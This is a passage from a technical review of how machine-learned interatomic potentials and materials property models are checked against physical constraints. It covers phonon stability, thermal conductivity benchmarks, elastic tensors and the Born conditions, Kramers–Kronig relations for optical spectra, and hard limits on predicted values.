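This explanation does not fit every model. MACE has rotation and translation built in and runs in double precision, so rigid motions of a relaxed cluster should barely change the energy it predicts. Yet the medium version of MACE-OMAT-0 scores only 0.43, probably because of how small eigenvalues are counted. If two parts of a cluster are loosely bound, a real vibration between them can fall below the 1% threshold and be counted as a seventh rigid motion. The Lennard-Jones control would not reveal this, because all its bonds are of one kind. For a conservative model, a low score is therefore a reason to look at the individual eigenvalues and does not by itself prove that the curvature is wrong.

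### Imaginary frequencies

When atoms move a distance Q along a phonon mode, the energy changes by ½ω²Q². If ω² is negative, ω is imaginary and the energy falls, so the structure is not at an energy minimum. A structure with no imaginary modes is dynamically stable. Every energy minimum must meet this condition, and researchers use it to screen proposed crystals.

However, an imaginary mode can be a numerical artefact. Pallikara and colleagues list incomplete relaxation, imprecise forces and a poor choice of supercell among the causes. A supercell gives exact frequencies only for waves that fit into it a whole number of times, and the program interpolates the rest. In one form of the oxide Bi₂Sn₂O₇, a 2 × 2 × 1 supercell gave an imaginary mode for a wave that repeats every two cells along the third axis. The imaginary mode disappeared with a 2 × 2 × 2 supercell, which holds the whole wave.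 A calculation on a single unit cell can also miss a real instability. It tests only vibrations in which all the cells move in step, so it does not detect an instability that makes neighbouring cells distort in opposite directions.

*A Practical Guide for Diagnosing Imaginary Phonon Modes in Metal–Organic Frameworks* (2026) gives a rule for classifying imaginary modes in MOF-5, a porous crystal in which organic molecules link clusters of metal and oxygen atoms. A mode is an artefact if it disappears when the researcher tightens one numerical setting, and it is intrinsic only if it remains in all such trials.

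This rule is not enough for a learned potential, because a model with the wrong curvature will give the same false mode at every setting. The researcher then needs reference data, such as DFT energies for a few structures displaced along the mode. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (Grandel, Benner and George, 2026) covers the energy along imaginary modes as well as ordinary phonons. Across 53 materials systems, the fine-tuned models outperformed both the original model and models trained from scratch. As few as 10 additional training structures brought significant gains.

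Some materials exist even though their structures have imaginary modes that are not calculation errors. Lead titanate (PbTiO₃) is cubic above 763 K and less symmetric below. The cubic structure has an imaginary mode because it lies at an energy maximum between two minima along that mode. At high temperature the atoms move across both minima, and their average positions are those of the cubic structure. A screen that rejects every structure with an imaginary mode would therefore reject this phase. Displacing the atoms along the mode and relaxing them again is more informative, because it leads to the structure at the energy minimum.

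The size of an imaginary frequency is a poor guide to how unstable a structure is. The simplest energy curve with two valleys is E = −½|ω²|Q² + cQ⁴, and each valley is ω⁴/(16c) deep, so the depth depends on c as well as on the frequency. Pallikara and colleagues give an example in a high-symmetry phase of tin sulphide (SnS), where the mode with the larger imaginary frequency has the shallower valley.

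The absence of imaginary modes shows only that small atomic displacements raise the crystal's energy. The crystal could still release energy by decomposing into other compounds, and the predicted frequencies could be inaccurate even if they are all real.

### Heat as a sum over vibrations

In an electrical insulator, phonons carry nearly all the heat. If the energy had only second-order terms, phonons would never collide, and a perfect crystal would conduct heat without limit. Collisions come from the third and higher derivatives. In the standard picture, the conductivity along one direction is a sum over all the vibrations:

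κ = Σ K_i, with K_i = C_i v_i² τ_i / V.

C_i is the heat capacity of vibration i, v_i is the speed at which it carries energy in that direction, τ_i is its average lifetime between collisions, and V is the volume of crystal that the sum covers. The second derivatives determine C_i and v_i. The lifetime also depends on the third derivatives, which a program estimates by displacing two atoms at once.

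In this sum, a model that underestimates the contribution of some vibrations and overestimates that of others can arrive at the right total. Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Conductivity Predictions with Foundation Atomistic Models*, designed a score, κSRME, that prevents this by comparing the vibrations one at a time:

κSRME = 2 Σ |K_i(model) − K_i(DFT)| / (κ_model + κ_DFT).

A second score, κSRE, compares only the totals:

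κSRE = 2 |κ_model − κ_DFT| / (κ_model + κ_DFT).

Both run from 0 to 2, and κSRE can never exceed κSRME. Three invented crystals with two vibrations each show the difference:

| DFT contributions | Model contributions | κSRE | κSRME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, both totals are 12. The differences are 4 and 4, so κSRME is 2 × 8/24, or 0.67. The second model halves every contribution and gets the same κSRME, so we need both scores to tell an error in the distribution of heat from an error in the total.

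κSRME does not detect cancellation inside a single vibration. If a model makes a vibration 20% too slow and its lifetime 56% too long, K_i comes out right, because 0.8² × 1.56 is almost exactly 1. Comparing the frequencies directly helps to find such errors, and Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* reports this comparison alongside the two scores.

### Right totals for the wrong reasons

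Póta and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) calculated the thermal conductivity of 103 compounds with several universal potentials and with DFT. *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware* (Neff, 2026) describes three outcomes of this work among models that predicted formation energies and stability almost equally well. Some predicted both the vibrations and the conductivity well. Others got the vibrations badly wrong but the conductivity right because their errors cancelled, and the rest got both wrong. For beryllium telluride, among other compounds, the researchers found that incorrect contributions added up to a correct total.

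For lithium bromide, DFT gave a thermal conductivity of 1.789 watts per metre per kelvin and the MACE model gave 0.948, a κSRE of 0.61. After the researchers trained the model on three more structures of the compound, its prediction agreed with experiment. This agreement is encouraging because DFT values are only a substitute for measurements, but it covers only one material.

### Results on the leaderboard

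The table shows eight models from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard of late November 2026. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well a model picks out stable crystals. The first four models learned from the same 1.58 million Materials Project structures, and the others learned from much larger sets.

| Model | Forces | F1 | κSRME |
|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP-MP-L | conservative | 0.761 | 0.466 |
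| SevenNet-l3i5 | conservative | 0.760 | 0.550 |
| BAM-MP-DeNS | conservative | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| ORB-v2 (MPtrj) | direct | 0.765 | 1.726 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | conservative | 0.935 | 0.081 |
| Prophet-OAME-MBD | conservative | 0.928 | 0.065 |
| PET-OAM-XL | conservative | 0.924 | 0.119 |
| eqV2 M | direct | 0.917 | 1.771 |

Within each group the F1 scores are close together, but κSRME varies by a factor of almost four in the first group and 27 in the second. If a model multiplied every contribution by the same factor, a κSRME of 0.119 would mean the contributions were off by 13%, and 1.771 would mean they were off by a factor of more than 16. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT leads the leaderboard overall, and Prophet has the lowest κSRME.

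All four direct-force models on the leaderboard have κSRME scores between 1.67 and 1.78, because their forces are not the slope of a smooth energy and small differences between those forces are unreliable. The direct-force version of ORB-v3 predicts conductivity competitively, which suggests that better training may avoid the worst of this problem. Conservative forces do not guarantee a good result, since the early conservative model CHGNet scores 1.717. Fu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary energy error is a better guide to its κSRME among models that conserve energy in simulations than among those that do not. Testing for energy conservation therefore makes the energy error, which takes less computation than κSRME, more informative.

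The curvature test predicts these results less well. CHGNet and MatRIS-10M-OAM have nearly the same curvature score, 0.39, but κSRME values of 1.717 and 0.218. PET-OAM-XL has the median curvature score, 0.61, but is among the best models for heat conduction. The curvature test checks a small cluster against an exact constraint, while κSRME compares crystals with DFT. A developer who could run only one of them before a phonon study would learn more from κSRME.

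In July 2026, 35 of the 40 models that Matbench Discovery listed for this task underestimated conductivity on average. One likely reason is that learned potentials tend to be too soft. Their training data come mostly from structures near equilibrium, and they underestimate how steeply the energy rises away from it. Softer bonds conduct heat more slowly. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the softness of their NequIP models on high-energy structures. The smallest model's forces averaged 86% of the DFT values, and the largest model's averaged 98%.

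### Penalties for broken symmetry and imaginary modes

Some predictions give no conductivity that can be compared with DFT. The sum over vibrations cannot include imaginary frequencies, and a crystal that loses its symmetry during relaxation no longer has the same set of vibrations as the reference. Póta and colleagues relaxed each crystal in two stages to help preserve its symmetry, and they gave the worst score, 2, to any compound with imaginary modes. Matbench Discovery relaxes the cell and atoms together in one stage, and gives a score of 2 to predictions with imaginary modes, broken symmetry or invalid conductivity data.

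The penalties strongly affect some models' scores. NequIP-MP-L failed on 8 of the 103 compounds, and only 2 of the failures involved imaginary modes. The eight penalties account for a third of its κSRME of 0.466, and the average over the other 95 compounds is about 0.34. Kavanagh and colleagues, who developed the model, report a κSRME of 0.368, so the score evidently depends on details of the procedure. Readers need the failure rate as well as the average to tell whether a model is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong on a few compounds.

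The penalties add little to the worst models' scores. The eqV2 M model failed on 6 compounds, and removing them lowers its κSRME only from 1.771 to about 1.76. A version of ORB-v2 trained on more data had no failures and no imaginary modes but still scored 1.734. It would have passed a dynamical stability test on every compound, even though its conductivities were almost entirely wrong. PET-OAM-XL, with its predictions averaged over rotations, also had no failures.

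### Training on phonon data

Developers can reduce these errors by training on the curvature directly. Koker and colleagues did this with Nequix MP, a small conservative model with 708,000 parameters. Their method, phonon fine-tuning, adds a term to the training objective that penalizes differences between the model's force constants and those from DFT. The full matrix of force constants for N atoms has 3N × 3N entries, which is too many to compute at every training step. For each structure, the program therefore picks one atom and one direction at random and computes only the corresponding column, so the work grows in proportion to N instead of N².

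The phonon data covered 8,510 materials and drew on 301,414 DFT calculations. On 1,000 other materials, errors in four vibrational properties fell by 55% on average. κSRME, which measures error in thermal conductivity, fell from 0.446 to 0.307, although the new term concerned only second derivatives of the energy and heat conduction also depends on third derivatives. The underestimate of conductivity also shrank. One of the 103 benchmark compounds acquired an imaginary mode.

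Phonon data describe crystals very close to equilibrium, so a model trained only on these data loses accuracy farther from equilibrium. Koker and colleagues alternated training steps on phonon data with steps on the original training data, and the F1 score for predicting stability fell only from 0.751 to 0.748.

They also tried ordinary training on the energies, forces and stresses of the displaced structures. These data contain all the information needed to work out the force constants, but the model's force constants became significantly less accurate than before. This may be because a displacement of 0.01 Å produces very small forces on most atoms, often smaller than the model's usual force error, so getting the differences right barely reduces the training loss. The result casts some doubt on the common practice of training on slightly disturbed crystals and expecting the model to learn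 the correct curvature.

The gain is smaller for models that are already accurate. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM scores 0.090 without phonon fine-tuning and 0.081 with it. This small improvement moves the model from third place to first on the leaderboard. Prophet reaches 0.065 without training on force constants, so other data and designs can do as well.

Training on more distorted structures is one of these other routes. Kavanagh and colleagues trained the same model designs on four datasets of up to 113 million structures and found that κSRME fell steadily as the dataset grew. The last enlargement, from 10.5 to 113 million structures, added mainly distorted versions of known materials and improved predictions of heat conduction much more than predictions of stability. Most of the remaining error came from the slowest vibrations, below 1 terahertz.

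Model design also limits accuracy in a way that more data cannot fix. The Allegro models use only atoms within 10 to 14 Å to determine the force constants. Kavanagh and colleagues removed interactions beyond such distances from the DFT data and recalculated the conductivities. This alone produced a κSRME of about 0.25 at the shortest range and 0.1 at the longest, which accounts for most of the gap between Allegro and NequIP.

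The benchmark is narrow, since its 103 crystals each contain only two elements and the reference values are DFT results at 300 K. Kavanagh and colleagues therefore also compared phonon frequencies for 26,234 structures from the Materials Project. Their models ranked in a similar order on these structures, with lower average errors than on the benchmark compounds.

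## Elastic constants and optical spectra

Up to 21 numbers describe how stiff a crystal is, and two curves describe how it responds to light. Physical laws link the numbers to one another and the curves to each other, so a model can predict each value fairly well on average and still describe a material that cannot exist.

### The stiffness tensor

A small deformation of a crystal has six independent parts: a stretch along each of x, y and z (numbered 1 to 3) and three shears (numbered 4 to 6). The stress has six matching parts, and for small strains it is proportional to the strain:

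σ_i = Σ_j C_ij ε_j, with C_ij = (1/V) ∂²E/∂ε_i∂ε_j.

The stiffness tensor is the 6 × 6 table of constants C_ij. Each constant is a second derivative of the energy with respect to strain, and the order of the derivatives doesn't matter, so C_ij equals C_ji and at most 21 constants are different. C11 measures resistance to stretching along x, C12 gives the stress along x produced by a stretch along y, and C44 measures resistance to one of the shears. If C11 is 100 gigapascals (GPa), a stretch of 0.1% along x takes a stress of 0.1 GPa. To calculate the constants, a program strains a relaxed crystal slightly in each of the six ways, lets the atoms settle, records the stress and fits a straight line to stress against strain.

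Most solids consist of many small crystal grains in random orientations, so engineers use averaged elastic moduli. For a cubic crystal, the resistance to uniform compression is the bulk modulus K = (C11 + 2C12)/3. The shear modulus G, the resistance to a change of shape, depends on how stress and strain are distributed among the grains. The Voigt average assumes that every grain has the same strain, which gives (C11 − C12 + 3C44)/5. The Reuss average assumes that every grain has the same stress, which gives 5(C11 − C12)C44/[4C44 + 3(C11 − C12)]. Researchers usually report the Hill average, the mean of the two.

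### Neumann's principle

By Neumann's principle, a physical property of a crystal has at least the symmetry of the crystal. A quarter-turn about z leaves a cubic crystal unchanged but moves the x axis onto the y axis, so equal stretches along x and y must require the same stress, and C11 = C22. Many other constants are zero by similar arguments. A cubic crystal has only three independent constants (C11, C12 and C44), and a hexagonal one has five.

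The reflection test described earlier applies Neumann's principle to stress by checking for shear stresses that symmetry forbids. If a model's energy does not change under rotation and reflection, its stiffness tensor obeys the principle automatically, as long as the crystal keeps its symmetry during relaxation. A violation can mean that the model breaks a symmetry, that relaxation distorted the crystal, or that the calculation was not precise enough.

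### The Born stability conditions

Straining a stable crystal must raise its energy, whatever the strain. The energy per unit volume is ½ Σ C_ij ε_i ε_j, which is positive for every strain only if all six eigenvalues of the stiffness tensor are positive. These are the Born conditions. For a cubic crystal under no external pressure they become

C11 − C12 > 0, C11 + 2C12 > 0 and C44 > 0.

Suppose a model predicts C11 = 100, C12 = 110 and C44 = 40 GPa for a cubic crystal. The bulk modulus is 107 GPa and the Voigt shear modulus is 22 GPa, and neither looks unusual. But C11 − C12 is −10 GPa. Stretching the crystal by 1% along x and shrinking it by 1% along y (ε = 0.01) changes its energy by (C11 − C12)ε², a drop of about 1 megajoule per cubic metre, so it would deform without any outside force. The Reuss shear modulus is also negative, at −15 GPa, but the Hill average is still positive at 3.3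 GPa. Someone who checked only the bulk modulus and the Voigt and Hill averages would take this for a soft but stable crystal.

The Born conditions cover only deformations that are the same in every unit cell, so a crystal can meet all of them and still have imaginary phonon frequencies at shorter wavelengths.

### Elastic constants compared with DFT

*Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Elastic Property Prediction* (Gao and Wang, 2025) compares four universal potentials with DFT results for 10,871 crystals from the Materials Project. The table gives the median relative error for two of the properties and the correlation between predicted and DFT shear moduli.

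| Model | Median error, bulk modulus | Median error, shear modulus | Correlation, shear modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterSim | −2.0% | −2.1% | 0.85 |
| MACE | +4.2% | +13.8% | 0.90 |
| SevenNet | +2.9% | +9.8% | 0.90 |
| CHGNet | −2.6% | −48.0% | 0.55 |

All four models predict the bulk modulus with little bias, but CHGNet's shear moduli are typically about half the DFT values. MACE and SevenNet overestimate the shear modulus, so the softness that lowers many predictions of thermal conductivity does not affect every model's elastic constants. MatterSim has almost no bias, but its errors are more scattered than MACE's, so its individual predictions are less reliable than its median error suggests.

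The average percentage error over eight elastic quantities ranged from 27.5% for SevenNet to 71.8% for CHGNet. Some of these quantities are differences between constants. The Cauchy pressure, C12 − C44, averages only 17.9 GPa, compared with about 104 GPa for the bulk modulus, so a modest error in C12 or C44 becomes a large percentage error in the difference.

Gao and Wang also tested whether each model agreed with DFT on which crystals are mechanically stable. SevenNet agreed on 98.3% of crystals, MACE on 98.1% and CHGNet on 93.4%. These percentages are weak evidence of accuracy because only 123 of the 10,994 crystals collected are unstable according to DFT, so a program that always answered "stable" would be right at least 98.9% of the time. The F1 scores near 0.99 are weak evidence for the same reason. A better measure would be the share of the 123 unstable crystals that each model identifies.

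The researchers then fine-tuned each model on strained versions of the 185 materials with the largest errors. On those materials, the average error fell by 23% for CHGNet, 21% for MatterSim and 18% for SevenNet, but rose by 14% for MACE. MACE's errors in the bulk and shear moduli fell, but its error in their ratio almost doubled. Since the models had trained on these materials, the results do not show whether fine-tuning helps with other crystals.

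### Elastic constants compared with measurements

A model can match DFT and still disagree with experiment, so *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compares universal potentials with measurements on about 1,500 minerals. The researchers simulated most of the minerals for 50 picoseconds at the temperature and pressure of the measurement. ORB and MatterSim completed every simulation, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of them. Even the best models had density errors above the 2–3% that the researchers consider acceptable.

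For 100 minerals with measured stiffness tensors, most of the models that gave stable simulations had average errors of 20–25% in C11 and 20–45% across the components. The errors in the shear constants C44 and C66 were among the largest. ORB's errors exceeded 80% for every component and reached 100% for C66, although its simulations were among the most stable and its densities among the most accurate.

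Elastic constants, like phonons, depend on second derivatives of the energy. Mannan and colleagues suggest that ORB fails because the version they tested predicts forces directly. The small strains make this plausible. The largest was 0.01%, which changes the stress by only 0.06 meV/Å³ if the elastic constant is 100 GPa, whereas the fine-tuned models of Gao and Wang had average stress errors between 0.5 and 5.7 meV/Å³ on their training data. A smooth model still gets the slope of stress against strain right, because its error hardly changes over such a small strain. If the stress is a separate output that varies irregularly, the irregularities can easily exceed the change in stress.

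The procedure may also contribute to the errors of every model. After each strain, the program moves the atoms only until no force exceeds 0.05 eV/Å. A strain of 0.01% changes the distance between neighbouring atoms by about 0.0002 Å, which produces forces of only a few thousandths of an eV/Å even with stiff bonds. The program would therefore calculate the stiffness of a crystal whose atoms hardly relax after the strain, which in many minerals is higher than the stiffness measured in experiments.

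UMA, which was trained on about 500 million structures, had average errors of 77% for the measured shear modulus and 79% for Young's modulus (resistance to stretching along one direction). Only ORB had larger errors. UMA's individual constants were about as accurate as those of the other stable models, so the large errors in the moduli probably come from errors that add up when the constants are combined, or from a few minerals with extreme errors. Extreme errors did occur in a smaller comparison, where the error in the shear modulus was 189% for calcite and −537% for lead, compared with 2% and 15% for DFT. If the minus sign has the same meaning as in the benchmark's density errors, the predicted shear modulus of lead is negative, which violates the Born conditions.

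### Violations of Neumann's principle in two-dimensional materials

*Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* (Maździarz, 2026) argues that benchmarks overlook Neumann's principle because they compare scalar properties. It tests models from seven families on 19 atom-thin sheets: three forms of molybdenum disulphide, five of silicon, four of germanium and seven of tin.

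In a sheet, C33 is the shear constant. Elastic constants are given in newtons per metre because the sheet has no definite thickness. A hexagonal sheet must be equally stiff in every direction within its plane, which requires C11 = C22 and C11 − C12 = 2C33. The table shows the results for one hexagonal form of silicon.

| Source of values | C11 | C22 | C12 | C11 − C12 | 2C33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
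| DFT | 104.5 | 104.5 | 52.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| MACE | 72.1 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| MatterSim | 72.6 | 72.6 | 22.7 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| SevenNet | 83.2 | 83.2 | 21.7 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| CHGNet | 65.9 | 66.1 | 18.0 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| PET-MAD | 80.2 | 80.9 | 25.1 | 55.1 | 55.2 |

Maździarz counts SevenNet, CHGNet and PET-MAD as violating the principle here, but the violations are at most about 1%, far smaller than the errors relative to DFT. MACE satisfies the principle exactly, but its C12 is only a third of the DFT value.

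The small mismatches may also have different causes. SevenNet has rotational symmetry built in, and CHGNet describes atoms by distances and angles, which rotation does not change. Their mismatches probably come from rounding or incomplete relaxation, and CHGNet's relaxed cell did have slightly unequal edges of 7.556 and 7.555 Å. PET models learn rotational symmetry from their training data, so PET-MAD's mismatch may come from the model itself. Repeating the calculation with a simple, exactly symmetric potential would show how much of a mismatch is numerical error.

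Other failures in the study were more serious. CHGNet and ORB predicted unequal unit-cell edges for a form of tin whose edges should be equal. Nequix predicted a flat structure for a silicon sheet that should be slightly buckled. CHGNet predicted that another form of tin is mechanically unstable, although DFT finds it stable. The check also depends on knowing the correct symmetry. In one form of molybdenum disulphide, DFT gives 68.1 for C11 and 78.9 for C22, and this difference is correct because the sheet is not hexagonal.

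Only MACE and MatterSim gave no unphysical result for any of the 19 sheets. Maździarz recommends them over Nequix, although Nequix had the lowest total error. The flattened silicon supports this recommendation, but a mismatch of a fraction of a percent is a weak reason to choose a less accurate model. The study also suggests that direct forces are probably not the whole explanation for ORB's poor elastic constants. It used the conservative version of ORB-v3, which reproduced the structures best but had the second-worst mechanical score. However, that score also includes the binding energy, which ORB predicts poorly.

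### Symmetry of the dielectric tensor

Neumann's principle also applies to the dielectric tensor, which relates an electric field in each direction to the polarization it produces. ε_xx must equal ε_yy in a crystal with a threefold, fourfold or sixfold rotation axis along z, and all three diagonal components must be equal in a cubic crystal.

A model can also predict equal tensor components for a crystal whose symmetry does not require them to be equal. Hsu, Bansil and Yan (2026), in *Symmetry- and Property-Aware Crystal Generation with Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Materials Design*, rewarded two crystal generators for structures whose predicted tensor had ε_xx = ε_yy and a different ε_zz. The two generators earned similar rewards, but 50.1% of the crystals from the one that applies symmetry operations had a rotation axis that makes ε_xx and ε_yy equal, compared with 1.4% from the one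 that places atoms freely. In crystals without such an axis, any equality is accidental, and a small change to the structure could remove it. Anyone who needs the equality should therefore check the crystal's symmetry as well as the predicted values.

### Causality and the Kramers–Kronig relations

The dielectric function extends the static response to light of any photon energy E. Its real part, ε₁(E), describes the charge movement in step with the light's electric field and largely determines how much the light slows down. Its imaginary part, ε₂(E), describes the movement that lags a quarter of a cycle behind the field and determines how much light the material absorbs.

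These two parts depend on each other because a material cannot respond to a field before the field arrives. Consider the response to a very short pulse, which is zero at all times before the pulse. We can write any such function as the sum of an even function of time and an odd one, which cancel before the pulse and are equal after it. Each can therefore be worked out from the other. When we break the response into frequencies, the even function gives ε₁ − 1 and the odd one gives ε₂, so ε₂ determines ε₁. One of the two Kramers–Kronig relations expresses this:

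ε₁(E) − 1 = (2/π) P∫₀^∞ E′ε₂(E′)/(E′² − E²) dE′.

The P means that the integral leaves out a vanishingly small, symmetric interval around E′ = E, where the integrand is infinite. The other relation gives ε₂ from ε₁.

Suppose that a model predicts ε₂ = 10 between 3 and 5 eV and zero elsewhere. At E = 0 the integral is simple:

ε₁(0) = 1 + (2/π) × 10 × ln(5/3) = 4.25.

A static dielectric constant of 8 from the same model would be inconsistent for any material. The relation also gives the rest of the curve, including ε₁ = 5.57 at 2 eV and −1.86 at 6 eV. Negative ε₁ is physically possible, and materials reflect light strongly at energies where it occurs.

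Predicted spectra often cover only 0 to 20 eV, but absorption at higher energies also contributes to the static dielectric constant. If ε₂ were 1 between 20 and 40 eV, that range would add 0.44 to the constant. Even a perfect spectrum therefore fails the test slightly when it is cut off at 20 eV. As with the numerical floor in other tests, we need to measure this error on reference spectra before attributing a violation to the model.

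### Non-negative absorption and the sum rule

In a material at equilibrium, ε₂ cannot be negative at any positive photon energy. A negative value would mean that the material amplifies light, as a laser does when supplied with outside energy. This test needs no reference data. Developers can guarantee that predictions pass by ending the network with a function that never returns a negative number, though this would be wrong for ε₁, which can be negative.

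The sum rule limits the total absorption:

∫₀^∞ E ε₂(E) dE = (π/2) ħ²e²n/(ε₀m),

where n is the number of electrons per unit volume, e and m are the electron's charge and mass, and ε₀ is the permittivity of free space. The electron density follows from the chemical formula and the volume of the cell, so this check needs no reference spectrum either. In the example above, the integral is 10 × (5² − 3²)/2 = 80 eV², which requires 0.037 electrons per cubic ångström. Silicon has 0.20 outer electrons per cubic ångström, so the spectrum would be possible for a material like silicon. If ε₂ were 100 over the same range, the spectrum would need 0.37 electrons per cubic ångström, more than silicon's outer electrons could supply.

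Because ε₂ is never negative, the sum-rule integral up to 20 eV cannot exceed the total over all energies, so a spectrum that exceeds this limit can be identified as wrong without data at higher energies. A spectrum below the limit may still have its absorption at the wrong energies. Unlike the sum rule, which gives more weight to high energies, the Kramers–Kronig relations are more sensitive to absorption at low energies.

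### How consistent the predicted spectra are

In *Deep learning of spectra*, Grunert, Großmann and Runge (2024) trained networks to predict spectra at 2,001 separate energies, using DFT results for 9,748 semiconductors and insulators. The training did not require neighbouring points to have similar values, but the predicted curves were smooth and approximately followed the Kramers–Kronig relations. The networks also left out small ripples caused by the limited numerical resolution of the DFT calculations, probably because the ripples vary between materials and are hard to learn.

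In *Attribute-Enriched Crystal Graph Learning for Optical-Spectrum Prediction and Photovoltaic Materials Discovery*, Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained one model for ε₁ and another for ε₂, then used the Kramers–Kronig relations to calculate each from the other and measured the mismatch. Cutting the spectra off at 20 eV causes some mismatch by itself, so they did the same with the DFT spectra as a baseline. The models' mismatch was 49.9% larger than the DFT mismatch when they derived ε₁ from ε₂, and 42.4% larger in the other direction. The cut-off therefore appears to account for much of the total mismatch, but the models add a substantial amount.

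Quach and colleagues conclude that the two parts agree well in shape but are not quantitatively consistent. The median correlations between predicted and derived curves were 0.997 and 0.993, but correlation ignores scale. If a model predicted the right ε₂ in the earlier example but doubled ε₁ − 1 at every energy, the static constant would be 7.5 instead of 4.25 and the correlation would still be exactly 1.

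*Equivariant Graph Neural Networks Improve Optical Spectra Prediction for Materials Screening* (Petersen, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single model to predict both parts at once, training it on spectra from a simpler theory and then on a smaller set from a more accurate one. The median error in the static dielectric constant was 0.074, compared with 0.121 for the previous best model. As a consistency check, the paper shows that when the model predicts one part accurately for a material, it usually predicts the other accurately too. This is weaker than a Kramers–Kronig test, because two curves can be about equally accurate and still contradict each other.

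The five worst outliers in this study were pure krypton crystals. Krypton appears in only two training samples, and the training data contain no other noble gases. The model also uses each atom's covalent radius (its size when it shares electrons in a bond), which means little for krypton because it does not ordinarily form such bonds. Accuracy for each element rose steadily with the number of training materials that contained it. Grunert and colleagues found a similar outlier in solid fluorine, probably because no other compound in their data contained neutral fluorine atoms.

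A Kramers–Kronig test may miss these failures, since a model can predict two consistent curves that belong to another material. Counting how often each element appears in the training data is easy and gives a better warning. The reference spectra can also pass this test and still be wrong, because many come from a simpler DFT method that ignores the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. This attraction can change the absorption considerably.

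### Deriving, penalizing or predicting directly

One way to make spectra consistent is to predict only one part and calculate the rest from it. Nguyen, Okabe and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble-Embedding Graph Neural Network*, tested this with GNNOpt, a network trained on only 944 materials. They compared spectra that GNNOpt predicted directly with spectra derived from its predictions of ε₁ or ε₂ alone. The table gives R² for the average energy of each spectrum, where 1 means perfect agreement with DFT. It does not compare the curves point by point.

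| Quantity | Predicted directly | Derived from ε₂ | Derived from ε₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption coefficient | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Extinction coefficient | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Refractive index | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Reflectance | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Direct prediction was the most accurate for all four quantities, though its advantage was small for the refractive index. Deriving absorption from ε₁ works badly because the integral spreads errors in ε₁ over the whole spectrum. For example, the true absorption is zero below a semiconductor's band gap, but even a small error in ε₁ produces false absorption there. Nguyen and colleagues recommend applying the Kramers–Kronig relations to the training data and then training a separate model for each quantity. However, the separate models' predictions may be inconsistent with one another. This could matter for an optical coating, whose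 design needs both the refractive index and the absorption, but hardly matters for a solar-cell search that needs only absorption.

The gap between predicting absorption directly and deriving it from ε₁ and ε₂ may shrink with more data. With a dataset of 9,915 materials, Quach and colleagues used both methods to estimate the maximum efficiency of a solar cell made from each material. The R² was 0.983 with direct prediction and 0.982 with derivation. However, their derivation was easier than GNNOpt's because they predicted both ε₁ and ε₂ and did not need the Kramers–Kronig integral. They also removed false absorption below the known band gap by setting all absorption there to zero before calculating the efficiency.

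Experimenters face the same problem when they calculate the refractive index from absorption measured over a limited range. Härkönen, Chen and Vartiainen (2026), in *Bayesian estimation of optical constants using mixtures of Gaussian process experts*, reduce the effect of the missing data by using an anchor point, an energy at which they already know the refractive index, and calculating only the difference from it. This difference depends much less on absorption at high energies. In the earlier example, the absorption between 20 and 40 eV adds 0.44 to the static constant but changes the difference between ε₁ at 3 eV and at zero by only about 0.005. A spectral model with an accurate static constant could use that value as its anchor, which would make deriving ε₁ from ε₂ more reliable.

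Another option is to penalize violations in the training objective. Grunert and colleagues proposed this for the Kramers–Kronig relations but did not test it. The penalty would have to allow for the training spectra's cut-off at 20 eV, because the truncated spectra break the relations and a strict penalty would push the model away from correct data. Quach and colleagues added a small penalty for negative ε₂, but they tested the Kramers–Kronig relations only after training.

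Quach and colleagues predicted absorption directly to screen 1,172 materials for solar cells, then checked 40 of the best candidates with DFT. In DFT, all 40 still had a maximum efficiency above 30%, and the model's average error was 1.1 percentage points. However, efficiency combines the whole absorption curve into one number, and some of the predicted curves were poor. For Cs₇NbIn₃As₅, the correlation with the DFT curve was only 0.38. Both efficiency calculations also used the same Materials Project band gap as a cut-off, so the comparison could not reveal an error in the gap.

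## Single-number predictions: limits, related properties and unfamiliar materials

Many property predictors return one number, such as a band gap, a hardness or the critical temperature below which a superconductor loses its electrical resistance. Researchers can compare this number with physical limits, with other properties of the same material and with the data the model learned from. They cannot use checks that compare a slope with a force or one curve with another.

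### Hard limits

A band gap is the energy an electron needs to jump from a material's filled states to its empty ones, so it cannot be negative. Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a bar narrows when stretched, must lie between −1 and 0.5 in a stable solid that is equally stiff in all directions. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) list 15 exact relations and 4 empirical ones from several fields in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*. They use these relations to find errors in values that software extracts from published papers, but the relations also apply to predictions.

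Some limits depend on the material. A battery electrode cannot store more charge than its atoms can exchange, so its maximum capacity is nF/(3.6M) milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g). Here n is the number of electrons exchanged per formula unit, F is 96,485 coulombs per mole and M is the molar mass in grams per mole. Lithium iron phosphate exchanges one electron and has a molar mass of 157.8 grams per mole, so its limit is 170 mAh/g. A prediction of 190 mAh/g for this material is wrong, although many other electrode materials exceed 190.

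Models seldom break such limits if their training data obey them. *An equivariant graph neural network for the elasticity tensors* (2023) reports negative bulk moduli for 3 of 1,021 test crystals, negative shear moduli for 2 and negative Young's moduli for 2, although every DFT value was positive. Passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that returned the same average modulus for every crystal would always pass. Developers can also guarantee a pass by replacing each negative band gap with zero, but the material is then predicted to be a metal, which may be just as wrong.

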